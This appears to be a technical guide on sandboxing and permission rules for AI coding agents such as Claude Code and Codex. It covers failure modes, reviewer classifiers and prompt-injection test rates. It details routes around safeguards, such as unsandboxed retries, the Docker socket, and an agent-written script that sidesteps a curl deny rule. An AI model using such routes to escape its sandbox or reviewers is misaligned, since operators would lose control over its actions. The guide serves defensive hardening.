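Specialists disagree about when a container is enough and when an agent needs a virtual machine. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* accepts any container for unattended work, whereas Podala Narasimha's *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) argues that an agent running generated code needs more than a standard container, because one kernel flaw is enough for an escape. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends virtualization but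 requires only restricted network access and blocked writes outside the workspace and to configuration files. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a compromise that uses virtual machines by default and containers only for jobs that need a graphics processor. The firm should choose based on where the code comes from. Installing an outside library can run scripts that nobody at the firm has read, which is a good reason to use a virtual machine with its own kernel.

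A separate kernel protects only what stays outside the virtual machine. If the operator mounts a developer's entire home directory into the virtual machine, the agent can read the credentials stored there. A bubblewrap sandbox that hides that directory would protect the credentials better.

### Off unless someone turns it on

In *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, Plaskett compared three coding agents for the security firm NCC Group in May 2026. He found that controls could differ widely between the desktop and command-line versions of the same product. The table combines his findings with the Codex defaults described in OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

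| Product | Sandbox as installed | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, command line | Off; the agent relies on permission prompts | Seatbelt or bubblewrap once enabled; none on native Windows |
| Claude desktop app, Code tab | Probably the same, since it appears to share the command-line version's code | As above |
| Claude desktop app, Cowork tab | On | Virtual machine |
| Cursor desktop app on macOS | On | Seatbelt |
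| Cursor command line | One of four modes, including "No Sandbox" | Seatbelt on macOS |
| Codex | On in the default permissions mode | Seatbelt, bubblewrap or a Windows sandbox |

According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default. A developer who switches to Claude Code from Codex or the Cursor app could easily assume that a sandbox is running.

Many other agents have no built-in sandbox to turn on. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven agents' source code, found in July that five lacked one: Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw. A sixth, Hermes, has none when it runs commands on the local machine, although it can send them to a container or a remote system. In OpenCode's source code, the word "sandbox" refers to worktrees, which are separate working copies of a repository. Worktrees keep sets of changes apart but don't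 restrict what a program can access. An operator comparing products should therefore ask which operating-system mechanism a "sandbox" uses.

Old configuration can also switch off a sandbox that was on. Codex has a newer system of named permission profiles, still in beta in July 2026, which does not combine with its older sandbox settings. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, if `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex uses the older settings instead of the default profile. A firm could write a strict profile while a forgotten file still selects `danger-full-access`, the mode without a sandbox. An administrator can prevent this by deploying a central list of allowed profiles, which makes Codex use the new system.

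Launch options change as well. In June, OpenAI still recommended `--full-auto` as a lower-risk way to run Codex with few interruptions. By the end of August, a blog post, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), reported that the option had been removed. Scripts that used it now need editing, and someone editing one in a hurry may choose full access to clear the error.

### When the sandbox cannot start

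On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs two packages: bubblewrap, which creates the isolated environment, and socat, which relays network traffic to the proxy. Even when both are installed, Ubuntu 24.04 and later block bubblewrap from creating that environment until an administrator adds an exception. If a package is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. In May, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* said Claude Code would show a warning when this happened. The October documentation describes the same fallback but doesn't mention a warning, so operators can't be sure developers will see one.

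A sandbox can also start with parts missing. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, the seccomp filter is optional. Without it, the sandbox does not block Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Some of these sockets give access to powerful services on the host.

Suppose 4% of the firm's 500 machines lack bubblewrap. If Claude Code fails open, 20 agents run without a sandbox. Every build still works, so the platform team hears nothing and the fault can persist indefinitely. If Claude Code fails closed, those 20 agents don't start and their developers complain, probably on the same morning. Even if each developer loses half a day, the firm loses ten working days once, and the problem ends when someone installs the package.

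Spot checks can easily miss a broken sandbox. If the sandbox isn't working on 20 of the team's 500 machines, a random check of 10 machines has about a 66% chance of missing all 20. The team would have to check about 70 machines for a 95% chance of finding at least one. It's much easier to set up every machine so that the agent can't start without a working sandbox, or at least so that the machine reports the failure.

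Claude Code refuses to start without its sandbox if `failIfUnavailable` is on. Anthropic describes the setting as intended for managed deployments that require sandboxing, which suggests that it left the setting off by default so that individual users on unsupported computers would get a working agent instead of an error. Some controls remain when the sandbox fails. Claude Code's auto-allow mode skips the approval prompt only for commands that run inside the sandbox, so without it commands return to the usual permission checks and an attentive developer sees more prompts. These checks are a fair defence of failing open while someone is watching, but a weak one for an unattended agent, and the defence no longer holds if the operator has also switched off the prompts.

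Codex avoids part of the dilemma by including its own helper. If bubblewrap is missing, Codex uses the helper and shows a start-up warning. The helper still needs permission to create the isolated environment, so it does not remove the Ubuntu restriction. On the first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux, where bubblewrap can't work, Codex rejects the commands it would have sandboxed, according to OpenAI's developer notes, *linux sandbox*. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* reports that since version 0.150.0, Codex on Linux has also blocked access to any path for which it can't determine the policy. Sandlock refuses to start if the kernel lacks the Landlock features it needs, because Wang and Zheng did not want it to enforce a weaker policy silently.

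When a product fails closed, its vendor gets support requests from people whose machines can't run the sandbox. Failing open avoids most of those requests but leaves customers to bear the risk. Organisations with a platform team are well placed to accept the complaints, since they can install the missing package on every machine before making the sandbox compulsory.

*Permission Denied* (2026), a study that evaluates coding agents in restricted environments, describes a thorough start-up check. Before each agent starts, a program confirms that every forbidden operation fails, even when attempted by a program that another program started, and that permitted operations still work. If a required check fails, the researchers discard the sandbox and build a new one. Without the test of permitted operations, a sandbox that blocks everything would pass.

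Operators can apply this approach on a small scale by having the agent try to write a harmless file outside its workspace. The agent has to run the command itself, because anything a developer types at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so a test typed there doesn't show whether the agent's own commands are sandboxed.

### Tools that the sandbox does not cover

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, and permission rules govern the built-in tools, so a sandbox setting can restrict less than it appears to. Anthropic notes that a `denyRead` entry in the sandbox settings doesn't stop the Read tool, and that the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit WebFetch, which retrieves web pages.

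*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), about keeping part of a research program hidden from a coding agent, warns that when one mechanism refuses access to a file, the agent may still be able to reach it through the other. The paper lists fifteen routes by which protected text could reach the agent and the control that covers each, but reports trying only two of the routes. A container would not have closed any of the fifteen, because the protected files were inside the project directory that the container had to mount. The firm should therefore keep any file the agent must never read off the machine or container where the agent works, even if several rules already forbid reading it.

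Other parts of the agent product can run with the developer's full access:

- Hooks run at set moments, such as before each tool call.
- Tool servers are separate programs that give the agent extra tools, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Claude Code's sandbox does not cover those that run on the developer's machine.
- Helper programs include the one that fetches a login key and the one that draws the status line.
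- If the agent controls the screen, it works on the real desktop.

Plaskett adds that in May 2026, Claude Code's dynamic workflows, which let the model write and run JavaScript, did not run in an operating-system sandbox. They relied on the developer to approve the script beforehand, but the developer could do so without opening the full text.

Vendors have reasons for leaving some of these out. A hook may enforce company policy or write a log that the agent must not touch, so it needs access the agent lacks. But tool servers often process the same untrusted material as the agent. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole development environment and everything it starts. The simplest way to do that is to run the entire agent inside the boundary. For Claude Code, this means using a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which is a separate package that applies Seatbelt or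 bubblewrap to the whole process. The runtime was still a research preview in November 2026. OpenAI describes a somewhat wider boundary for Codex, which covers its built-in file operations as well as the commands it starts.

### Commands and retries that leave the sandbox

Some tools don't work in a sandbox, so vendors provide ways to make exceptions. Plaskett found one in every agent he reviewed. Each exception is reasonable for the tool that needed it, but an operator can easily make it broader than that tool requires.

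Claude Code checks the whole command line against the `excludedCommands` patterns, and the line runs outside the file restrictions and network proxy only if every command in it matches. If the firm excludes `docker compose *`, a line that installs libraries with `npm ci` and then starts containers will remain restricted unless another entry covers `npm ci`. An operator who sees that line fail may add an entry for `npm ci`, but this would also run the libraries' install scripts with the developer's full access every time.

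Docker is incompatible with the sandbox, so many firms will need some exception for it. In May, Anthropic suggested excluding `docker *`, which covers every Docker command. By October it was recommending narrower patterns such as `docker compose *` and warning about the broad one. A firm that followed the earlier advice should check its settings file, because updating the documentation didn't change it. If a tool needs access to only one more directory or host, Anthropic recommends granting that and keeping the tool in the sandbox.

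Retries are easier to overlook, because nobody has to name a command in advance. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. The permission mode determines who decides:

| Permission mode | Who approves the unsandboxed retry |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic approval of edits | The developer, in a prompt labelled "unsandboxed" |
| Auto mode | A classifier |
| `dontAsk` | Nobody; Claude Code refuses the retry |
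| `bypassPermissions` | Nobody; the retry runs |

An allow rule that matches a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox. Otherwise, a developer has to decide, usually while trying to get a failed build to pass, which is a bad time to weigh the risk. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents these retries. Excluded commands still run outside the sandbox, and so does every other command if the sandbox failed to start, so this setting works properly only together with `failIfUnavailable`.

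In Codex, permission rules can have a similar effect. According to OpenAI, these rules determine whether commands that start with given words are allowed to run outside the sandbox, held for approval or forbidden. An operator who writes a broad allow rule to reduce prompts may therefore also remove the isolation boundary for the commands it matches.

### Containers with access to the host

A container isolates the agent from the host only if the operator leaves off the options that give it access to the host. People often turn these options on to fix a build. A privileged container has nearly the same powers as an administrator on the host. A container that uses the host's network can reach services that accept connections only from the same machine, and it may bypass a filter that the operator placed on the container's own network. A broad mount, such as the host's whole disk or a home directory,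 exposes everything in it to the agent.

Anthropic says that access to the Docker socket effectively grants access to the host, even though it looks like a small grant. Programs use the socket to control Docker on the host, and Docker can start new containers with any privileges and mounts. A firm whose build starts test containers will eventually be asked to mount the socket into the agent's container. A virtual machine with its own copy of Docker lets the agent start those containers without exposing the host's Docker.

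Firms that run containers through Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of them, can refuse these options centrally. Kubernetes's "restricted" security standard blocks privileged containers, use of the host's network and mounts from the host's disk. Podala Narasimha recommends it for every area where agents run. His hardened sandbox also runs the process without administrator rights, stops it from changing its own system files, gives it no credential for the cluster, and sets fixed limits on its memory and processing time. He reports no measurements of how well this works, but each restriction removes an ability that a build-repair agent rarely needs.

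Putting one sandbox inside another can weaken the inner one. Bubblewrap fails in an ordinary unprivileged container, and Claude Code offers `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` to make it start. Anthropic says this considerably weakens security and recommends it only where the container already provides enough isolation. For the same problem, OpenAI advises relying on the container for isolation and running Codex inside it with `danger-full-access`. This can be sound if someone has checked the container, but the same command removes all protection if a developer runs it on a laptop without the container. OpenAI also cautions that even in the container, a malicious project could send out anything present, including Codex's credentials.

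### Files that trusted programs run later

A sandbox restricts a program while it runs, but the files the program writes remain afterwards. If a trusted program outside the sandbox later treats one of those files as instructions, it acts on them with its own access. Editors, version-control tools and command shells load settings from files, and some of those settings can start other programs. Plaskett lists several sandbox escapes of this general type in the agents he reviewed. The vendors have fixed them.

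Vendors now protect the best-known of these files as well as the agents' own settings. Codex makes the `.git` and `.agents` directories read-only even in a workspace where it can otherwise write. Claude Code protects shell start-up files, editor settings and parts of `.git`, and allow rules can't override that protection. The sandbox runtime has a narrower gap on Linux. It lists the files to protect at launch, so it doesn't reliably protect those in a repository the agent creates or copies during the session. Anthropic advises operators to review anything the session created.

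No such list can include the source code, because the agent's job is to change it. A developer who runs the agent's new test script on an unprotected laptop gives the script access to everything on the laptop. The firm can reduce this risk by testing the agent's changes in a sandbox and having a person review them before anyone runs them elsewhere. *Steerability via constraints* describes a strict version, in which the agent copies the repository from a read-only mount and has no writable path back to the host. A person collects the agent's changes as separate branches at the end of the day.

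A long-lived sandbox is also a risk because it collects credentials, code from earlier projects and leftover scripts, which anyone who gains control of the agent can use. NVIDIA suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly.

### A hardened setting for the build-repair agent

The hypothetical firm's agent starts when a build breaks, often with nobody watching, and it runs install scripts from outside libraries. Anthropic considers Claude Code's built-in sandbox insufficient alone for fully unattended work. A sensible choice is therefore to run each repair in its own small virtual machine, with the whole agent inside it and the built-in sandbox as a second layer. Bubblewrap works at full strength in a virtual machine that has its own kernel, so the firm doesn't need the weaker nested mode.

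This also solves the 4% problem for these repairs, because the firm installs bubblewrap, socat and the seccomp filter once, in the image from which every virtual machine starts, instead of relying on 500 separately maintained computers.

The platform team should build the virtual machine as follows:

- It contains a fresh copy of the one repository and no mount of the developer's home directory.
- The agent runs as an ordinary user without administrator rights.
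- If the tests need containers, Docker runs inside the virtual machine, and the host's Docker socket stays outside.
- The network filter is outside the virtual machine, so it still applies to a command that leaves the inner sandbox.
- The agent delivers its work as a branch for a person to review, and the firm then deletes the virtual machine.

Claude Code has no setting that requires a virtual machine. Anthropic says the built-in sandbox is the only kind of isolation that the product enforces itself, so the firm has to use its device-management software to keep developers from running the agent elsewhere. As a fallback, it should deploy the following settings centrally, both in the image and on the developers' machines:

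```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "enableWeakerNestedSandbox": false,
    "filesystem": { "disabled": false }
  }
}
```

The first two lines turn the sandbox on and stop Claude Code from starting without it. The third removes the unsandboxed retry. The fourth keeps developers from enabling the weaker nested mode, and the last keeps them from switching off file isolation. From version 2.1.285, this configuration also makes Claude Code ignore repository settings that would loosen the sandbox, including excluded commands.

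Developers can still exclude commands from the sandbox in their own settings files, because Anthropic provides no way to lock `excludedCommands` centrally. On a laptop, an excluded command can reach everything the developer can. In the virtual machine, it runs outside the inner sandbox but is still confined to the virtual machine.

On native Windows, these settings make Claude Code exit at start-up, since its sandbox doesn't run there. If a fifth of the firm's developers use Windows, an administrator will get 100 complaints and be tempted to remove `failIfUnavailable` for everyone. The firm should therefore move those developers into the virtual machine or Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 before it deploys the settings.

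## Writing permission rules and approval settings

The virtual machine keeps the build-repair agent away from the developers' computers, but the agent still has a repository, a credential for the git host and a connection to the package mirror, which it could use to delete a branch or push unreviewed code. Permission rules and approval settings determine which of these actions need someone's consent.

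### From a command to a decision

Claude Code checks a shell command using the text the model wrote. It splits a compound command such as `npm test && git push` at its operators and removes certain prefixes that only affect how a program runs, such as `timeout 30`. It then compares each part with the deny, ask and allow rules, in that order. An asterisk in a rule matches any text, including spaces. According to Anthropic, one denied part blocks the whole line, and the line runs without a prompt only if every part matches an allow rule or is one of the built-in read-only commands.

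Claude Code usually asks for approval when it can't determine whether a command is allowed. For example, it asks about any command longer than 10,000 characters because it can't fully parse commands of that length. If a command begins by setting an unfamiliar environment variable, deny rules still match it but allow rules don't.

Other products resolve conflicts between rules differently. Docker's agent, for example, checks allow rules before ask rules. If a firm allows all git commands but requires approval for `git push`, Claude Code would ask before pushing, whereas Docker's agent would push without asking. A firm that moves its rules from Claude Code to Docker's agent could therefore lose an approval step, even though the rules still cover the same commands.

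A Claude Code plugin can include a "mod", which is code that runs inside Claude Code and can approve a call even if a deny rule blocks it. By default, this is possible only if the machine has no managed settings (configuration that an administrator deploys centrally) and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login. An automated job that signs in with an API key could easily meet both conditions.

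### Text patterns that match too much or too little

A permission rule's pattern matches the text of a command, but the person writing the rule usually wants to control what the command does. The table lists some documented cases in which matching the text did not control the behavior as intended.

| Rule in Claude Code | What its author probably wanted | What it does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
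| Allow `Bash(git * main)` | Routine work on the main branch | Allows any git subcommand if the line ends in "main", and options that make git start another program | Name the subcommand, as in `Bash(git log *)` |
| Allow `Bash(devbox run *)` | The project's usual tasks | Allows any command after `run`, including one that deletes files | One rule per task, such as `Bash(devbox run npm test)` |
| Deny `Bash(git push *)` | No pushes | Misses a push with an option before the word "push" | Limit the credential on the git host |
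| Deny `Write(docs/**)` | No changes to the documentation | Never matches | `Edit(docs/**)` |
| Deny `Read(/secrets/**)`, in a developer's user settings | Protect each project's `secrets` folder | Protects a folder inside `~/.claude` | An absolute path, which starts with `//` |
| Deny `Read(./.env)` | Keep every program out of the file | Stops the file tools and common shell commands, but not a script that opens the file itself | Turn on the sandbox, which also applies the rule to scripts |

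In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* included the first rule in a sample allow list, along with `Bash(* --version)`, which matches any program. By October, Claude Code showed a start-up warning about allow rules with an asterisk before the subcommand. A firm that copied the sample may still have both rules.

People rarely complain about a rule that permits too much, so operators have to look for these errors themselves. The simplest way is to have the agent attempt a harmless example of each forbidden action.

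### Matching on fields

Some systems compare named fields instead of text, usually the user, the action and the resource. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, works this way. A Cedar rule for the hypothetical firm might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"build-repair",
  action == Action::"push",
  resource == Repository::"web-shop"
)
when { context.branch like "repair/*" };
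```

The git host is a much better place than the developer's machine to enforce rules about where an agent can push code. A plain `git push` takes its destination from git's configuration, so no pattern matched against the command's text can determine where the code will go. The host can check the account, repository and branch when the request arrives, however the command was worded.

Claude Code's rules for some tools match fields rather than text. `WebFetch(domain:github.com)` compares the host name in the requested address, so it avoids the problems of doing this with the text-based `curl` rule. Deny and ask rules can also test a tool's parameters. `Agent(model:opus)`, for example, matches helper agents for which Claude requests the model "opus". It misses a call that gives the model's full name, and even `Agent(model:*)` misses a call that leaves the model out. Matching fields is more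 reliable than matching text only if every call fills in the field the same way.

Shell commands are hard to reduce to fields that a rule can check. An enforcement layer can record that the agent ran `npm test`, but what that command does depends on the files in the repository. A firm that wants precise rules has to give the agent narrower tools, such as one that only opens a pull request, and restrict the general-purpose shell.

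### A rule set for the build-repair agent

The firm's first rule set could be short:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm ci)", "Bash(npm test *)", "Bash(git commit *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(curl *)", "Read(./.env)"]
  }
}
```

Suppose a developer uses Claude Code in Manual mode, where it asks before running any shell command that isn't read-only or covered by a rule. The sandbox is on, but the developer has turned off automatic approval of sandboxed commands. After a day of prompts about small scripts, the developer adds the rule `Bash(node *)`, which allows every command that starts Node, the program that runs JavaScript.

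| Action | With the first rule set | After adding `Bash(node *)` |
|---|---|---|
| `npm ci` | Runs | Runs |
| `npm test && git commit -m "Fix build"` | Runs, because rules allow both parts | Runs |
| `git push origin repair/login` | Asks | Asks |
| `curl https://example.com/lib.tgz` | Blocked | Blocked |
| `node scripts/check-versions.js` | Asks | **Runs** |
| `node scripts/get-lib.js`, a script the agent wrote to download the same file | Asks | **Runs** |

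The last row defeats the purpose of the `curl` rule, although that rule still works. The sandbox's network filter would stop the download if the address weren't on its allowlist. But the new allow rule also approves retrying the script outside the sandbox, so on a laptop where retries are enabled, the script could run again without the filter or a prompt. The hardened settings for the virtual machine turn these retries off. A firm that needs them elsewhere can add the ask rule `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)`. Anthropic says this rule prompts for retried Bash commands even if an allow rule matches, and even in the mode that skips other prompts.

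Replacing `Bash(node *)` with a rule for the one script would help less than it seems, because the agent can edit the script. `npm test` has the same weakness, since it runs whatever the repository defines as its tests, and the agent's job is to change that repository. The rules catch ordinary mistakes and hold obviously risky actions for review, but the firm still needs the sandbox and a limited credential to contain an agent that follows planted instructions.

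Broad rules like this one are common. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command starting with `python`. One had permanently allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no sandbox or approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of Claude Code's command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, but it is unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those who had written rules.

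Even careful rules can allow more than their stated purpose requires. OpenAI has published a rule from its own configuration that allows `kubectl get`, `describe` and `logs` so engineers can inspect Kubernetes resources while debugging. Kubernetes also stores passwords and keys as resources, and `kubectl get` can read them if the login it uses has permission. An operator who copies the rule should check what that login can read.

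For unattended repairs, the firm can use the same rules in `dontAsk` mode, which blocks any action that would otherwise need a prompt. This would block the push, so the firm's own pipeline has to push the branch after the agent finishes. The firm also has to select `dontAsk` explicitly. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while scripted runs started in Manual.

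### Combining approvals with the sandbox

An operator can set Codex's sandbox mode and approval policy to leave two checks, one or none. The table shows the main combinations when no other rules are set.

| `approval_policy` | `read-only` sandbox | `workspace-write` sandbox | `danger-full-access` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `untrusted` | Both checks; asks about anything except known-safe reads | Both checks; can edit files in the workspace but asks before running untrusted commands | Prompts only |
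| `on-request` | Both checks; asks before edits or network use | Both checks; asks before leaving the workspace or using the network | Almost nothing, because there is no boundary to ask about |
| `never` | Sandbox only | Sandbox only | **Neither check** |

OpenAI offers the bottom-right combination as a single option, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short. The cell above it is easier to choose by accident, since "on-request" suggests that someone will be asked. With either of the first two sandboxes, `never` is less dangerous than it sounds, because Codex works within the boundary and can't ask to leave it. This suits an unattended job.

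These settings apply to the whole session, but commands that match an allow rule run outside the sandbox and without approval, even under the safest-looking combination of settings. OpenAI's *Auto-review* therefore recommends precise prefixes, such as `["cargo", "test"]`, over broad ones, such as `["python"]`.

In Claude Code, a developer who selects `bypassPermissions` without first turning on the sandbox has neither permission prompts nor an isolation boundary. According to Anthropic's figures from August 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Explicit deny and ask rules still apply, but most people who choose the mode to save time probably haven't written many.

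Turning the sandbox on can surprise a firm with a carefully written allow list, because Claude Code by default runs most sandboxed commands without a prompt, even if they aren't on the list. Deny rules still apply, and so do ask rules for particular commands, but an ask rule for the whole shell usually doesn't. To limit automatic approval to commands on the allow list, the firm has to set `autoAllowBashIfSandboxed` to `false`. On laptops, this brings back the prompts that the sandbox was supposed to replace. In the unattended virtual machine, nobody sees prompts anyway, so the only drawback is that a repair occasionally fails.

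### How carefully people review prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented and only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they pay more attention when a decision covers more work.

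A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Anthropic, working through a research vendor, paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

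The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not harm anything of their own. A developer responsible for a live database would probably be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to support making auto mode the default. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes didn't change.

Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. At that rate, a developer would see 16 prompts instead of 100 and never reach the point where the testers did worst. But fewer prompts aren't enough, because even early in a session the testers let through about five out of six dangerous commands. An operator shouldn't rely on a routine prompt alone to protect anything whose loss would be serious.

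### When a second model reviews the action

Codex and Claude Code can both send decisions to a reviewing model, but the reviewers receive different evidence. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision, and removes tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions. Anthropic has since added some facts about the environment to the classifier's input, such as whether a repository is public. OpenAI's reviewer also receives the agent's visible messages and the tool outputs, and can run read-only checks, but it doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning.

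If an agent wants to cancel job 4417, a classifier that can't see tool outputs may have no way to find out whose job that is. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with a common checking procedure. When the request stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, the models approved 60% of forbidden cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them. The experiment had no attacker planting text in those outputs, so it doesn't show that Anthropic should include them.

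The reviewers also examine different actions. In Claude Code, the classifier doesn't review file edits inside the project. Allow rules let other actions skip it, but auto mode suspends rules that Anthropic knows would let arbitrary code run, such as the firm's `Bash(node *)`. Those rules apply again when the user switches modes, and Anthropic admits that its list of them will always be incomplete. In Codex, the reviewer reviews only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 went to review and seven were denied. The reviewer would have missed any harmful action among the other 9,280, such as the agent deleting good code in its own workspace.

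Published error rates vary enormously with the test:

| Reviewer and test | Bad actions approved | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: 52 real cases of overreach; 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic staff | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Codex: synthetic cases of overreach; real requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
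| Codex: synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | Not measured |
| Yang and colleagues: operations tasks with vague requests | Claude Code 54%, Codex 93%, Qwen Code 80% | 37%, 10%, 31% |
| Yang and colleagues: the same actions with the permitted scope stated | 8%, 20–26%, 20% | 2%, 3%, 2% |

The vendors' own tests give much lower error rates than Yang and colleagues' experiment, in which Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of forbidden actions and 37% of permitted ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The benchmark's requests were deliberately ambiguous. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying whose, while the answer key permitted deleting only the user's own. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs, so no reviewer could have known about it.

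Operators can correct this fairly easily by stating the scope. When Yang and colleagues added it to the requests and reran the tasks, the three agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The researchers took their scope statements from the answer key, so the statements were complete, but a busy administrator's won't always be. Using stronger models as reviewers did not reliably help. For Codex, the stronger model approved 82 of 84 forbidden actions, compared with 77 for the default one.

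Codex made another kind of error even with the scope stated. In one run, its reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised and approved 16 of them anyway, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. A firm can address this by writing a reviewer policy that requires refusing any action the user hasn't authorised, however small the likely damage.

The hypothetical firm can give Claude Code's classifier its own rules in plain language:

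```json
{
  "autoMode": {
    "environment": ["$defaults", "The company git host and package mirror are trusted."],
    "hard_deny": ["$defaults", "Never connect to the production database."]
  }
}
```

The `$defaults` entries insert Anthropic's built-in rules, so an operator who leaves these entries out can replace those protections with a single sentence. For the same reason, OpenAI tells customers to copy its whole default policy before editing it.

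Both reviewers fail closed, meaning they block an action when the review fails. This is the safe choice, but it can make a broken reviewer look strict. When Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's reviewer, the number of forbidden actions approved fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But the model had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage of review, and Claude Code counted each refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134. An operator who changes the reviewing model should track blocked legitimate work as well as missed threats.

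Repeated refusals also stop the agent. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process in a scripted run with nobody to ask. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive denials, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

The agent's own model may matter more than the reviewer in stopping planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack both products through a browser tool, with 720 attempts against each model. Across three Claude models, 0.09% of attacks succeeded without auto mode and none succeeded with it, so the reviewer had little to stop. Codex's reviewer cut the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% with full access to about 6%. The test left out both companies' browser safeguards, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly afterwards.

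Neither vendor presents its reviewer model as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems, and OpenAI's testers misled its reviewer into approving commands. A reviewer model can take over well from a tired person clicking through routine prompts, but it is a poor substitute for a sandbox.

### Proving what a rule set permits

Testing a policy with examples, such as the six actions above, can't show that no other action gets through. For policies built on fields, software can sometimes prove that none does. John Backes and colleagues at Amazon described one such tool, Zelkova, in "Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT" (2018). Zelkova translates an Amazon Web Services access policy into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true.

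Let P(r) mean that the policy allows request r, and Q(r) that the firm's requirement permits it. The solver looks for a request for which P(r) is true and Q(r) is false. If it finds one, the firm has an example of unwanted access. If it proves that none exists, the policy never allows more than the requirement, for any user, action or resource the language can describe. The same method can check a new policy against the old one to show whether an edit has added any access.

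Suppose someone deletes the line about branches from the Cedar rule above to fix a failed push. An analyser that compares the two versions could return a push to `main` as an example of a request that only the new version allows. A reviewer might overlook the missing line in a long file but would be unlikely to miss that example.

Amazon designed Cedar to make this kind of analysis practical. The language has no loops, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. It refuses a request unless a rule permits it, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. In *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Craig Disselkoen and colleagues describe proving properties of a mathematical model of the language. Because those proofs don't show that the production code is correct, they also compared the code with the model on large numbers of generated inputs. The proofs exposed four bugs, and automated testing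 found 21 more.

Zelkova handles wildcards, so the wildcards in Claude Code's rules don't by themselves rule out this kind of analysis. An analyser could prove that no command matching the allow rules begins with `git push`. The proof would be of little use, because it would cover the wording of commands and not what they do. The agent could still run a test script that pushes.

A proof about fields covers only the requests that reach the policy check. Zelkova's results are valuable because programs reach Amazon's services through interfaces that check the policy on each request. An agent on a laptop has many routes that bypass such checks. If the firm checks tool calls at a gateway with a proven Cedar policy but also gives the agent a shell and a git credential, the agent can push directly to the git host. The gateway never receives the request, so the push goes through even though the proof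 is still valid. To prevent this, the firm has to block the other routes with the network filter or apply the policy at the git host, which receives every push.

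## Restricting network access

A network filter can close most of the routes that bypass a policy check. It also limits the harm when an agent follows planted instructions, because an attacker gains nothing from stolen data until the data leaves the runtime. The hypothetical firm must specify its two permitted destinations, the git host and the package mirror, by address, port and host name. Products interpret the same entry differently.

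### How egress filters work

When `npm ci` fetches a library, it first looks up the mirror's host name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numeric address. It then connects to that address, usually on port 443, and sends its request over an encrypted connection. An operator can intervene at each step.

A firewall checks each connection's address and port against a list, regardless of which program opened the connection. This works well for the firm's own servers, whose addresses rarely change. Public websites often share addresses and move between them, so a list of their addresses soon permits too much or too little. OpenAI supplies a sample firewall for running Codex in a container but calls it a starting point. It advises operators who filter by domain to refresh the addresses as DNS answers expire.

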